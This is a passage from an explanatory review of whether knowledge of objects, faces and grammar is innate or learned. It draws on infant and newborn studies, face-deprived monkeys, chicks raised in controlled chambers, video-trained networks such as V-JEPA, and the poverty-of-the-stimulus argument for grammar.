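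The failure of the hill experiment does not directly weaken the case for innate knowledge of objects or of efficient action, because an inborn liking for helpers would be closer to an innate reward than to core knowledge. Such a liking would still be difficult to explain with Byrnes's theory, since recognising help requires some understanding of what another character is trying to do, and he expects inborn detectors to respond to much simpler cues. If young infants have no such liking, this problem for his theory does not arise.

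### Where an expectation comes from

The studies that Kunin and colleagues combined are good evidence that infants have expectations about objects and agents during their first year, but they do not show that infants are born with these expectations. Margoni and colleagues acknowledge that looking times usually reveal little about how infants acquired an expectation.

The design of a habituation experiment makes the two test events equally new compared with what the infant saw a few minutes earlier, but it cannot make them equally common in the infant's everyday life. An infant who has spent three months seeing dropped things fall might find a hovering ball strange only because it is so rare. A system that learned to predict what usually happens next might also fail to predict the hovering ball, and researchers have begun to give artificial networks similar tests.

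Younger infants showed a larger surprise effect, but they also look longer at everything, and researchers may design simpler experiments for them. The larger effect therefore may not be evidence of innate knowledge, even though learned expectations should presumably grow stronger with age. Kunin and colleagues suggest testing infants of many ages with the same events, or following the same infants as they grow. Learning would be the better explanation if the effect appeared only after infants had seen many examples, but it would have had less time to produce an effect that was already strong at the earliest age and stayed the same.

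Newborns have had less time to learn than older infants, but their behaviour is harder to interpret, as the dispute over newborn imitation shows. If newborns copy an adult who sticks out a tongue, that would be impressive innate knowledge, because babies cannot see their own faces and would need some inborn way to match the sight of a tongue to the movement of their own. But they may stick out their tongues because the adult's face excites them, as flashing lights and music seem to do.

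To tell copying from excitement, researchers need to test at least two gestures, such as sticking out the tongue and opening the mouth. A baby who copies should make each movement more often after seeing it than after seeing the other. A baby who is merely excited might stick out its tongue after any interesting sight. If babies match only the tongue gesture, excitement could still be the cause, because the adult's tongue may be more interesting to watch than an open mouth.

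The experiments with stroboscopic motion avoid this problem because they compared how long newborns looked at two displays. But they tested only whether newborns see the visible parts of a moving object as connected. The evidence that infants expect a ball to fall comes from older infants, who have had months to learn it.

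## Whether faces are built in or learned

Faces are a better test case than falling balls because babies respond to face-like patterns within hours of birth, researchers can raise monkeys that have never seen a face, and the competing views lead to different predictions about the same brain. If evolution supplied knowledge of faces, an animal should know something about them before it sees one, and parts of its cortex might respond more strongly to faces than to other things from the start. If evolution supplied only a crude detector and some rewards, a newborn might turn toward anything roughly face-like, but its cortex should not respond more strongly to faces until the animal has seen many.

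### What newborns follow

Researchers have tested what attracts newborns by moving simple patterns in front of them and measuring how well they follow. *Origins of Knowledge* reports that babies a few hours old followed three spots arranged like two eyes and a mouth better than a scrambled face, an upside-down face or a blank shape. Mark Johnson, who had also studied the chicks' preference for heads and necks, published one of these experiments with colleagues in 1991.

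Johnson and John Morton explained such results with a two-process theory, described in *Face perception and processing in early infancy*. The first process, Conspec, is an inborn detector below the cortex that responds to coarse patches of light and dark arranged like a face and guides the baby's attention toward them. The second, Conlern, is learning in the cortex, which gradually becomes expert at faces from the examples Conspec keeps supplying. The detector can be crude because most things with that arrangement in a newborn's surroundings are faces. Byrnes's account of spiders has the same structure.

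Some researchers doubt that the detector has anything to do with faces. A face has more features in its upper half than in its lower half, and the part of the retina that sees the upper visual field may be more sensitive. *Face Processing in Early Development* describes an experiment in which newborns preferred patterns with more elements at the top, whether or not they looked like faces. However, *Origins of Knowledge* reports that newborns followed top-heavy patterns less well than faces, so the evidence conflicts. Margaret Livingstone, a neurobiologist at Harvard, and her colleagues accept that early looking depends on structures below the cortex but reject the idea of a face template.

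Another result is harder to explain by top-heaviness alone. Powell, Kosakowski and Saxe (2018), in *Social Origins of Cortical Face Areas*, cite a study in which one-day-old babies preferred black dots on a white oval to white dots on a black one. The dots are arranged the same way in both patterns, but only the first resembles dark eyes in a pale face. Newly hatched tortoises that have never seen a face share the chicks' preference for face-like patterns, according to *Face detection mechanisms*. Tortoises receive no parental care, so this preference may not have begun as a way to find parents.

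Researchers have reported that fetuses turn toward face-like patterns of light, but *Free viewing biases for complex scenes in preschoolers and adults* notes that critics have questioned the method. The newborn studies are stronger evidence. They support the idea of an inborn bias that helps babies look at faces, but responding to three spots arranged like a face requires much less than knowing what a face is.

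### Monkeys that never saw a face

Adult macaque monkeys have several small brain regions, called face patches, that respond more to faces than to other objects. They lie along a groove in the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* reports repeated scans of four normally raised infants, done to see when these patches appear. At one month, the regions that would become face patches already responded more to films of monkeys than to films of scenery, but they responded just as strongly to objects. Clear face patches took five or six months to develop.

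For *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (2017), Arcaro, Schade and colleagues raised three rhesus macaques without letting them see faces. The infants had toys and moving, fur-covered substitute mothers, and the people who fed and played with them wore welders' masks. A curtain hid the other monkeys, though the infants could still hear and smell them. The researchers compared the infants' brain scans with those of four monkeys that had seen faces normally.

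The deprived monkeys had weak face patches or none, but they had regions that responded most strongly to hands, bodies and scenes, in about the usual places. Their hand regions were larger than normal, averaging 311 cubic millimetres in the area studied, compared with 202 in the other monkeys. The deprivation had therefore affected one category and left the rest of the visual system largely intact.

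When the monkeys looked freely at photographs containing both faces and hands, all four normal monkeys looked more at the faces, while all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. Arcaro and colleagues concluded that monkeys learn to look at faces because faces bring rewards.

Yoichi Sugita had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces* (2008), which describes monkeys that saw no faces for 6 to 24 months. When he later showed them photographs, they preferred faces and could tell individual faces apart, whether human or monkey. After a month of seeing only one of the two species, they became good at distinguishing its faces and had trouble with the other's.

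These results conflict less than they seem to. A monkey could turn toward faces using a detector below the cortex and still have no face patches, so Sugita's findings do not contradict the brain scans. Sugita also gave monkeys a choice between faces and objects, while Arcaro and colleagues gave theirs a choice between faces and hands, which had probably been the most interesting things in those monkeys' lives. A monkey with a weak inborn interest in faces could look at them more than objects but less than hands.

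Species and age may also matter. *Face processing in animal models* points out that Sugita used Japanese macaques and cites another study in which rhesus macaques raised without faces showed signs of a coarse inborn representation at three weeks. Arcaro and colleagues did not test where their face-deprived monkeys looked until the monkeys were 90 days old. Interest in schematic faces declines within weeks of birth in both humans and macaques, so Arcaro and colleagues could have missed an early preference.

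Arcaro and colleagues argue that Sugita's result was unreliable. His deprived monkeys looked at faces more than objects on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and neither was their ability to tell faces apart. This is a fair reason not to rely on the study. But a non-significant result is also only weak evidence that the monkeys had no preference, especially when they looked at faces more on average.

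Even if the monkeys could tell faces apart, they may not have used inborn knowledge of faces. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained an artificial network to recognise objects from images that contained no faces. It could still distinguish faces about as well as a normally trained network. Some of its units came to respond more strongly to faces than to other objects, though less selectively than usual. Features learned from other objects can therefore be enough to tell faces apart.

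### Whether the patches withered

The deprived monkeys might have been born with face patches and lost them through disuse, as Hubel and Wiesel's kittens lost connections from the closed eye. Arcaro and colleagues reply that nobody has found face patches in newborn monkeys, so there is no evidence that the deprived monkeys had any to lose. They think that calling a face region innate when it appears only after an animal sees faces would make the theory almost impossible to disprove.

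This is a good argument, but it depends on brain scans that can miss activity in very young animals. Powell and colleagues note that electrodes have picked up visual responses in newborn macaques that blood-flow scans missed. Electrodes could also reveal a weak early preference for faces, which would make withering a reasonable explanation again.

Seeing faces later does not fully repair the loss. Sharma and Livingstone (2025), in *The role of early visual experience on facial expression and identity tuning*, tested three deprived monkeys two, three and five years after they began seeing faces. Only the monkey with five years of experience had stopped preferring to look at hands. In all three, neurons in cortex that normally specialises in faces still responded to a mixture of faces and hands. The researchers could not tell from these neurons which monkey's face the animal was seeing, or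 whether its expression was threatening or neutral, although they could in normal monkeys. The study tested only three deprived animals, but the result suggests a sensitive period for learning about faces. It is consistent both with face-specific responses withering without experience and with their never forming.

### Face areas in human infants

In human adults, the best-known face region is the fusiform face area, on the underside of the brain. Two other regions respond to faces but seem to do different jobs. One, in the superior temporal sulcus, responds to changing expressions and voices. The other, in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, responds to people and events that matter personally to the viewer.

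Awake infants are difficult to scan because they must stay still to within a millimetre in a dark, noisy machine. An early attempt, *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants*, scanned six infants and found no region that responded more to faces than to objects. In *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy*, Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2024) combined scans from 65 infants, aged about two and a half to nine and a half months, who watched films of faces, bodies, objects and scenes.

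All three regions responded most to faces, even in infants under five months. This preference tended to grow with age in each region, but the increases were small enough to be due to chance. In *Origins of Face Responses in the Human Cortex*, Saxe and Kosakowski (2025) argue that the early responses contradict the idea that face processing spreads slowly from visual areas at the back of the brain to social areas at the front. If they are right, the order in which regions of the cortex physically mature does not determine the order in which they start to respond to faces.

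Scalp recordings of electrical activity suggest a slightly later start. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants’ brains* found responses to faces only after four months. The timing may differ because one method is more sensitive, or because films of moving faces engage infants more than a rapid series of pictures.

Neither method can show that these regions are innate. Even the youngest infants scanned had been looking at faces for more than two months. Saxe and Kosakowski say researchers still need to separate the effects of maturation from those of learning. The scans do show that the cortex can specialise quickly, which any account based on learning must explain.

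### Why faces end up in the same place

People born blind provide another test. Powell and colleagues describe studies in which these people's face areas responded to sounds such as laughing, chewing and whistling. The response pattern was so similar to that of sighted people that researchers could use it to tell whether a sighted person was watching faces or scenery. Some of the blind participants had been born without eyes, so not even light through closed lids could have shaped this part of their brains.

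Other researchers have taught blind people to recognise faces by ear, using devices that turn pictures into sound. Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022), in *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, found that after training, people blind from birth had stronger responses to faces than to other kinds of picture in regions including the fusiform gyrus, where the face area lies. Plaza, Renier and colleagues (2023), in *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*, report a similar result in the left fusiform face area.

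This doesn't necessarily contradict the monkey experiment, where the regions failed to develop without the sight of faces, because the blind people had experienced faces in other ways. They had heard people speak and laugh, had probably touched faces, and in two of the studies had learned the shapes of faces. Their results show that something besides vision can determine where the brain processes faces, though it need not be knowledge of faces.

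One possibility is that the genome supplies a coarse map of the visual field and doesn't need to supply a picture of a face. Arcaro and colleagues found that the visual cortex of newborn monkeys already has such a map, in which neighbouring parts of the cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the scene. Animals look directly at faces, so faces repeatedly activate the areas for the centre of vision, while scenery fills the edges and activates other areas. Each area would then specialise in whatever usually activates it. Because the map is inherited, face patches form in the same places in every monkey.

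But the map cannot explain everything. In monkeys that looked at hands instead of faces, the hand regions grew but stayed mostly in their usual place, deeper in the groove. If only central vision mattered, the face patches should have come to respond to hands. The hand regions might have stayed in place because hands and faces differ in other simple features, such as fine detail. The map also relies on visual input, so by itself it does not explain the responses in people born without eyes.

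Powell and colleagues therefore suggest that inherited wiring also connects future face areas to the medial prefrontal cortex, which responds to rewarding social interaction. When a parent smiles, talks and strokes a baby at the same time, signals from this region would strengthen those areas' response to whatever the baby is seeing. Babies seem to care about interaction as well as appearance. They look away if a parent suddenly becomes still and unresponsive, even though the face is just as visible. In blind people, voices and touch could activate the same connections.

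This proposal is close to Marblestone and Byrnes's view because it holds that the value of social contact helps teach the cortex. Its weak point is that most of the evidence that the medial prefrontal cortex responds to social cues comes from infants at least four months old, weeks or months after babies start to prefer responsive people. An inborn social reward might instead come from below the cortex, but in 2018 Powell and colleagues knew of no direct neural evidence that primates have even the simpler face detector there.

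### Learning before birth

The coarse map forms before an animal has seen anything, partly through the spontaneous retinal activity that Spelke thinks may prepare depth perception. This activity sweeps across the retina in waves, so neighboring cells fire closer together in time than distant ones, and the visual system can learn from these differences in timing.

In a simple model, a neuron in the brain adds up its inputs, and a connection strengthens whenever its input is active together with the neuron. Averaged over many waves, the change in connection i is

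Δwᵢ = η Σⱼ Cᵢⱼwⱼ

where wⱼ is the strength of connection j, Cᵢⱼ measures how often inputs i and j fire together, and η is the learning rate. Suppose cells A and B are neighbours and C is far away. Let C be 1 for a cell paired with itself, 0.8 for A and B, and zero for either of them paired with the distant cell. If the neuron's connections start at 0.4 from A and 0.3 from each of the others, the connection from B grows about twice as fast as the one from the distant cell (0.62η against 0.3η). If the neuron can support only a limited total strength, the distant cell eventually loses its place. The neuron ends up responding to one small part of the retina.

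Whether this map is innate depends on the definition. It is learned in the sense that activity changed the connections, and Byrnes allows that a newborn's cortex may have been learning in the womb. But the activity came from the animal's own retina and carried no information about the outside world, so the map could count as innate by Spelke's definition of learning. Raising animals in the dark or without faces cannot settle this, because it does not stop the waves.

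The brain can learn from the waves which retinal cells are neighbours, but not that eyes go above a mouth. To learn that, it would need face-like patterns, which the genome would have to specify, as with Spelke's simulated objects.

### How a moving hand can teach gaze

A small inborn cue can also guide learning after birth. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman's model starts by detecting "mover" events, in which one thing sets another moving. *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (Harari, 2021) describes how the model uses these events to collect examples of hands from ordinary videos with no hands labelled. The model then learns to recognise hands by their appearance and by their position relative to the rest of the body.

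The model also learns about gaze from the same events. According to the Weizmann Institute's *From Innate Biases to Complex Visual Concepts*, it pairs an image of the person's face at the moment the hand touches the object with the direction from the face to the object. After enough examples, it can estimate from the face alone where a new person is looking. Slides from the research centre CBMM describe a test on 700 images of eight people, in which the model trained on seven people and estimated the gaze of the eighth. Its accuracy approached that of adults under similar conditions.

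This is strong evidence that a learner can get from a simple cue to a subtle social skill without an inborn concept of hands or looking. It does not show that infants learn this way. It also does not explain how face detection arises, because the model starts with a working face detector. It does suggest why the deprived monkeys were so interested in hands. Their carers' gloved hands constantly moved toys and food, so a brain that noticed mover events would have singled them out.

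### What experiment would decide

The most useful experiment would repeat the deprivation study and start testing in the first days of life. Researchers would show the monkeys an upright face-like pattern, the same pattern upside down, an equally top-heavy pattern that does not resemble a face, and a version with light and dark reversed. They would record with electrodes from the superior colliculus and the areas that normally become face patches, then repeat the tests every week or two.

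If neurons in the cortex preferred faces before the monkeys had seen one and later lost that preference, this would suggest that the patches had withered, and the case for innate knowledge in the cortex would be much stronger. If the preference began in the colliculus and was only relayed to the cortex, that would support the two-process theory. If neither region distinguished the face from the top-heavy pattern, the newborn preference would probably be a general visual bias.

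A second experiment would test whether the detector matters for learning. Researchers would turn it off in monkeys that see faces normally and check whether face patches still form. They would have to find the right cells first, because silencing the whole colliculus would disrupt eye movements and change what the animals looked at.

Testing the role of social reward requires a different kind of controlled rearing. Powell and colleagues predict that infants who see faces only as photographs paired with juice will develop abnormal face areas. They also predict that if social partners communicate through some other moving display, the face areas could specialise in that display instead. The masked carers' hands came close to being such a display but did not take over the face patches, which is some evidence against the second prediction. A fairer test would use a display that fills the centre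 of the infant's view, as a face does, and responds to everything the infant does.

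## Whether object knowledge can be learned from video

Researchers can list every video an artificial network was trained on, but nobody can list everything a three-month-old has seen. If a network with no built-in concept of an object learns from ordinary video to predict that hidden objects persist, then object persistence can at least be learned by watching. The same test applies to solidity (objects do not pass through one another) and continuity (they move along unbroken paths).

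The first successful models could not settle whether object knowledge can be learned from video, because they started with objects. ADEPT, from 2019, keeps an estimate of where each object is even while something hides it. In 2022 Luis Piloto and colleagues introduced PLATO, which learned physical expectations from experience. But *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) points out that PLATO's input was already organised into objects. PLATO showed that a learner whose input is already divided into objects can learn how they behave, which a defender of core knowledge would expect.

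### Measuring a network's surprise

V-JEPA, a network from Meta, has no such head start. It trains on videos with large blocks missing and no labels for the objects or for which events are possible. One part, the encoder, turns the visible portions into a representation, which is a long list of numbers. Another part, the predictor, estimates the representation of the missing portions. Because V-JEPA does not have to predict every pixel, it can ignore unpredictable details such as the texture of a carpet.

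Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, gave V-JEPA a violation-of-expectation test. The network received the first frames of a video and predicted the representation of the frames that followed. The researchers used the average difference between the predicted and actual representations as the error, E. They then compared two videos that matched except for one impossible event:

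surprise = E(impossible) − E(possible)

A positive result counts as correct, and guessing would be right half the time. The researchers also tested untrained networks to check whether some pairs differed in a way that allowed a correct answer without any learning.

### What V-JEPA learned

V-JEPA was right on 98% of pairs in IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. On two other test sets, it was right on 66% of pairs in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks.

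The results varied by principle. On IntPhys, a smaller V-JEPA trained only on tutorial videos scored between 84% and 86% on permanence, continuity and constant shape, while untrained networks scored about 51%. On GRASP, it scored 98% on whether objects need support, compared with 58% for untrained networks. But it showed no reliable improvement on solidity, collisions or constant colour. V-JEPA therefore learned only part of what Spelke attributes to the object system.

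V-JEPA still scored over 70% on each principle in the IntPhys test when it was trained on only 128 hours of video. An infant who is awake for ten hours a day would see that much in two weeks. However, the training repeated each hour about 2,000 times, for a total equivalent to 30 years of video.

Garrido and colleagues conclude that understanding intuitive physics does not require hardwired core knowledge. This is a good argument against the claim that a general learner could never discover that objects persist, but it does not show that infants discover it this way. Evolution can build in something an animal could also have learned, especially if learning it would be slow or risky, as Vallortigara suggested.

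The scores also depend on how researchers calculate them. For each model and principle, Garrido and colleagues used the number of initial frames that gave the best result. Doing this for every model keeps the comparison fair but inflates all the scores. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports that the original V-JEPA scored only 50.7% on GRASP under a different procedure.

### Harder tests

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) used more realistic scenes, with shadows, cluttered backgrounds and moving cameras. Each scene has four versions. For example, a ball might roll down a path with or without a brick in the way, and either change direction or carry straight on. The ball can carry straight on only if there is no brick, so a network cannot succeed by treating one kind of movement as strange. V-JEPA scored 54%, its successor V-JEPA 2 scored 58%, and people scored 96%.

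A network might have the relevant information even if its prediction errors do not reveal it. To check, researchers train a probe, a small program that classifies events as possible or impossible from the network's internal activity. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, counted an IntPhys 2 scene as correct only if the probe rated both possible videos as more plausible than both impossible ones. Random ratings would achieve this in one scene out of six. The best probe reached 74% with VideoMAE, which learns by filling in missing pixels, and 66% with V-JEPA 2. VideoMAE's higher score weakens Garrido and colleagues' suggestion that predicting representations is the key to learning physics.

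Networks that generate video contain such information too. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes of one generator averaged 81% on IntPhys and InfLevel, compared with 71% for a version of V-JEPA 2. But a probe learns from examples that people have labelled as possible or impossible, and infants get no such labels. The network itself may also never use the information the probe finds.

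Prediction error can also be misleading. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, made videos of a ball falling toward either a solid platform or a gap. In each case the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. V-JEPA 2 had a larger average error when the ball stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it. Its error therefore followed the ball's movement rather than the platform's solidity, and was lower on average when the ball fell through a solid platform than when it landed on one.

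Sometimes a network's error arises away from the impossible event. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, measured the error separately in the part of the picture where the event occurred. For one partly trained network, this local error and the error over the whole picture gave different answers in 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of those pairs, the network got the right answer only because of errors elsewhere in the scene. Infants' looking times have a similar weakness.

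### Whether the networks remember hidden objects

Xie and Alanwar tested object permanence more directly. They showed V-JEPA 2 a moving ball, then hid the strip it was moving along. They checked whether the network's prediction for the hidden strip was closer to what it would be with the ball still there or with the ball gone. In 92% of scenes, one version of the network at first made a prediction closer to the ball still being there. About a quarter of a second later, its prediction in every scene was closer to the ball being gone. A trace of the ball remained, but it was too weak to change this result.

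This version scored 84% on IntPhys, so a network can do well on a test of object permanence while retaining very little information about a hidden object. How long that information lasts depends partly on what else is visible. When Xie and Alanwar also hid most of the surrounding scene, as happens during V-JEPA's training, this version retained information about the ball for 1.1 seconds, although two others still lost it quickly.

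After 3,000 more training steps on artificial scenes of balls in boxes, the network predicted that the ball would be in the box every time. Its IntPhys score rose to 93%, but training without boxes raised the score just as much, which is another reason to doubt that the score measures permanence. Further training on ordinary video, which is more relevant to infants, extended a network's memory for a moving ball to between 1.1 and 1.6 seconds. Networks can therefore learn something like permanence from video. But these networks still usually lost track of a hidden object that was standing still, which infants aged five and a half months seem to remember.

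### Video from children's cameras

Most of these networks learned from internet videos, which look very different from what a baby sees. The SAYCam recordings are closer to a baby's view. Three children wore head-mounted cameras for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months, producing nearly 500 hours of video. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) describes an early attempt to train networks on these recordings without labels and test them on 26 kinds of object. Emin Orhan, Brenden Lake and others have since shown that general-purpose networks can learn useful representations of objects from SAYCam. Networks can also learn from such recordings to connect words with objects, although *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), citing work by Wai Keen Vong and Lake, notes that it is unclear how robust this learning is.

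Recognising a cup is different from knowing that it still exists inside a cupboard. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of SAYCam and tested it on IntPhys 2. It scored 50%, the score expected from guessing. V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video, scored only 52% in the same comparison. The test was too hard for both networks, so we can't judge from these scores whether video from a child's viewpoint is better or worse to learn from.

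Xu and Cai used easier tests and BabyView, a larger collection with about 868 hours of recordings. Their V-JEPA scored near 50% on the test set introduced with PLATO and only in the mid-50s on IntPhys. This suggests that a child's view does not make object knowledge easy to learn. But their network was smaller than the best V-JEPA and processed about a hundredth as many clips, so the type of video may not explain the low scores.

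A different network did much better with the same recordings. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained this network on pairs of frames less than half a second apart. It received all of the first frame and a random 10% of the second, and had to fill in the rest. The first frame shows what things look like, so the network can use the small pieces of the second to work out how they have moved.

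The researchers could then test the network on objects without further training. They specified that a small patch of a picture had moved and looked at what else moved in the network's prediction. When they moved a patch of a cup, the rest of the cup tended to move with it while the table stayed still. The infants in Kellman and Spelke's study had used the same cue when they treated parts that moved together as one object.

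The network scored close to 100% on most tests of what happens when a hand pushes, lifts or separates objects, while V-JEPA 2 trained on the same recordings did not. Training on 132 hours from one child worked almost as well as training on the whole collection, even with a single pass through the recordings in roughly the order they were made. The tests were fairly lenient, since a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the starting picture was. They did not cover object permanence, because a network whose input is only two frames cannot track an object that stays hidden for longer.

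This is the best evidence that a child's visual experience contains enough information to learn about objects, but the network relied on a procedure that Aw and colleagues designed to move a patch and interpret the result. They suggest that evolution might have supplied similar circuits, and call this "architectural nativism" because the structure is innate and the content is learned. The structure mattered, since the network did substantially worse when the researchers hid equal amounts of both frames.

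### How much time infants have

Children's recordings are also a poor guide to what newborns could have learned. SAYCam begins at six months and BabyView at about five, when infants already pass many tests of object knowledge. An older baby also sees more clearly than a newborn and can choose what to look at and pick up.

Aw and colleagues estimate that their network's full training corresponds to about 95 days of waking experience. By that measure, it made most of its progress on the physics tests within about eight days, but needed about 66 days to make similar progress at separating objects from their surroundings. Three-day-old newborns treated the visible parts of a moving object as connected. The comparison is rough, because everyday scenes are much harder than the displays that newborns saw. Even so, if newborns acquired this ability entirely by learning, they would have to learn much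 faster than the network did.

Limited experience is less of a problem for the view that older infants learned what they know about objects. By three months, an infant has been awake for about as many hours as BabyView contains. Infants also receive information that these networks do not, including touch, sound and the results of their own movements. Su and colleagues suspect that action may be important. The case for innate object knowledge is therefore strongest for abilities that appear within days or weeks of birth.

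### Chicks and networks in the same world

Researchers can control everything a chick sees from the moment it hatches. Justin Wood and colleagues raise each chick alone in a white chamber, where screens on two walls show a single virtual object. Even the food is grain, because a heap of grain does not hold together as a solid object does. They can then simulate the chamber, record what a chick would see as it moves around, and train networks on those images.

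*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) reports that chicks raised this way can recognise their object from new angles after seeing it from a limited range of views. Transformers, the kind of network behind most modern AI, also learned to do this when trained on simulated views from the chamber. Like chicks, they relied on the fact that images seen close together in time usually show the same thing.

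These networks did much better than the simulated agents in the embodied Turing test, which fell far behind real chicks. But the networks had an easier task, because the agents had to learn to act as well as see, while the researchers trained a separate program to extract answers from the transformers' output. Together, the results suggest that chicks do not need innate knowledge of particular shapes, but that something else they hatch with helps them use what they see.

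Some of that help may come from activity before hatching. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) explores this possibility with artificial networks. If prenatal training gives a network useful starting structure, spontaneous activity such as retinal waves could do the same for an animal.

Chicks' object recognition depends on what they see. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks recognised objects with surfaces but failed with line drawings of the same objects. Object permanence seems to be different. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) describes two experiments with eight chicks each. In the first, the chicks grew up in a virtual world where nothing ever hid anything else, yet passed tests of object permanence. In the second,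 objects moved instantly to another place whenever they were out of sight. The chicks saw this happen thousands of times and still behaved as if hidden objects stayed where they had disappeared.

The chick result is stronger evidence for innate knowledge than any of the video results are against it. A network that learned only by prediction should come to expect objects to jump if it was raised in a world where they always do, but the chicks did not. But both groups were small, and the chicks may have been following a simple inborn rule, such as going to the last place they saw the object. A similarly simple rule did well in Xie and Alanwar's test, where a program that just copied its last view of a stationary ball was counted as remembering it in 97% of cases.

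Hiding an object in a box and then moving the box would distinguish between these explanations, because the object would no longer be where the chick last saw it. If a chick raised without seeing anything hidden followed the box the first time, a rule of searching where it last saw the object could not explain its choice. V-JEPA 2 and Nvidia's video model Cosmos both fail this kind of test without special training.

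## Whether grammar must be innate

Only humans have grammar, so researchers cannot test whether it is innate by raising animals in controlled chambers, as they do with chicks. Instead, they compare what children know about grammar with what they have heard, and test whether artificial networks can learn as much from equally limited input.

The linguist Noam Chomsky has argued since the 1960s that children could not work out grammar just from the speech they hear. In his view, they are born with a Universal Grammar, a set of constraints that rules out most of the grammars they might otherwise consider. These constraints would be innate knowledge specific to language.

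### One question, two rules

Linguists call Chomsky's main argument the poverty of the stimulus. Its classic example is the way English-speaking children learn to ask yes-or-no questions. A child who hears "The boy can swim" and "Can the boy swim?" could infer either of two rules:

- Move the first auxiliary verb (a word such as "can" or "is") to the front.
- Move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front.

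In short sentences the two rules give the same result. They differ when another clause comes before the main verb, as in "The boy who is laughing can swim." The second rule correctly gives "Can the boy who is laughing swim?", while the first gives the ungrammatical "Is the boy who laughing can swim?"

The first rule looks simpler, because it requires only finding a word. To use the second, a child must recognise that "who is laughing" is part of a larger phrase. Children nevertheless end up with the second rule. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set out the reasoning roughly as follows:

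1. The speech a child hears fits many different grammars.
2. Children still reliably arrive at the right one.
3. It is not obvious how a general method of learning could pick it out.
4. Children must therefore have inborn biases specific to language.

The last step is the weakest. Every learner needs some inductive bias, but showing that the one needed to learn grammar applies only to language requires a further argument.

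### What children hear

Corrections from adults could help a child choose between the rules, as could hearing questions like the one about the laughing boy. But adults rarely correct children's grammar explicitly, and Yang and colleagues cite a 2002 estimate that fewer than 0.1% of the sentences adults say to children would distinguish the rules. In their own collection, which also included adult conversation and simple books, the figure was 0.22%.

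Rare sentences can still be numerous. If sentences average eight words, 10 million words contain 1.25 million sentences, and 0.22% of those is 2,750 examples. The argument therefore depends on how much a learner can learn from a tiny fraction of what it hears, and on whether other sentences help indirectly.

Children also take years to master these questions. In a 1987 experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama, children aged roughly three to four and a half got them right 38% of the time, while older children, up to almost six, got them right 80% of the time. Young children might lose track of a long sentence, so their lower score does not show that they use the wrong rule. But children who take years to master these questions have plenty of time to learn the right one.

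### Children who create structure

Deaf children sometimes develop more grammar than anyone has shown them. Most deaf children have hearing parents, and some of those parents know no sign language. Their children invent gestures, called home sign, to communicate with the family. The psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow and her colleagues found that these children combine gestures in consistent orders and that their gestures have more structure than their mothers' do.

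In Nicaragua, a whole language developed from such beginnings. Deaf children there had little contact with one another until special schools brought them together in the late 1970s and the 1980s. They created a shared sign language, and younger children who joined later made it more systematic. Hearing people describing something rolling downhill often show the rolling and the descent in a single gesture. Ann Senghas and her colleagues reported in 2004 that the first signers often did the same, but later signers more often used two signs in sequence, as speakers use separate words.

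This is better evidence for an inborn bias than the rarity of certain questions, because children cannot copy structure they have never encountered. But the bias need not be a grammar. People who want to be understood have good reason to order their signs consistently, and separate signs for "roll" and "down" can be reused in other sentences. Home sign also remains much simpler than Nicaraguan Sign Language, so a community and successive generations of learners seem to matter too. Kirby and Tamariz (2021), in *Cumulative cultural evolution, population structure and the origin of combinatoriality*, consider emerging sign languages promising for studying how the properties of language arise.

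Mathematical models show how generations of learners can reshape a language. Suppose each learner hears some sentences, d, adopts a language, h′, with probability P(h′|d), and then produces the sentences that the next learner hears. The chance that the new learner adopts h′ is

P(h′) = Σ_d P(h′|d) Σ_h P(d|h)P(h)

where P(h) is the chance that the previous learner spoke language h. If all learners start with the same prior, meaning the same view of how likely each language is before they hear any of it, languages that are as common as the prior predicts will stay that common. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes earlier models in which the influence of the first language eventually disappeared and only the prior mattered.

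If real languages change like this, the features they share reflect biases in the people who learn them, as nativists argue. But those biases could come from memory or attention. Grammar might also emerge from communication itself. *The Emergence of Grammar through Reinforcement Learning* (Wechsler, Shearer and Erk, 2025) describes a model in which some messages are more common than others, and reinforcement gradually strengthens speakers' habits until they look like obligatory rules.

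### What networks learn from a child's share of words

Large language models learn much of grammar without any built-in constraints specific to language. GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on every part of the test that Yang and colleagues designed around Chomsky's argument, so a general learner can acquire these rules from text. But today's models train on trillions of words, while a child hears an estimated 6 million to 60 million by age five.

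In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The smaller limit is near the low end of estimates of how many words a child has heard by age five, and the larger is closer to the number heard by early adolescence. The organisers want to make training more efficient and to find out what lets children learn language from so few words.

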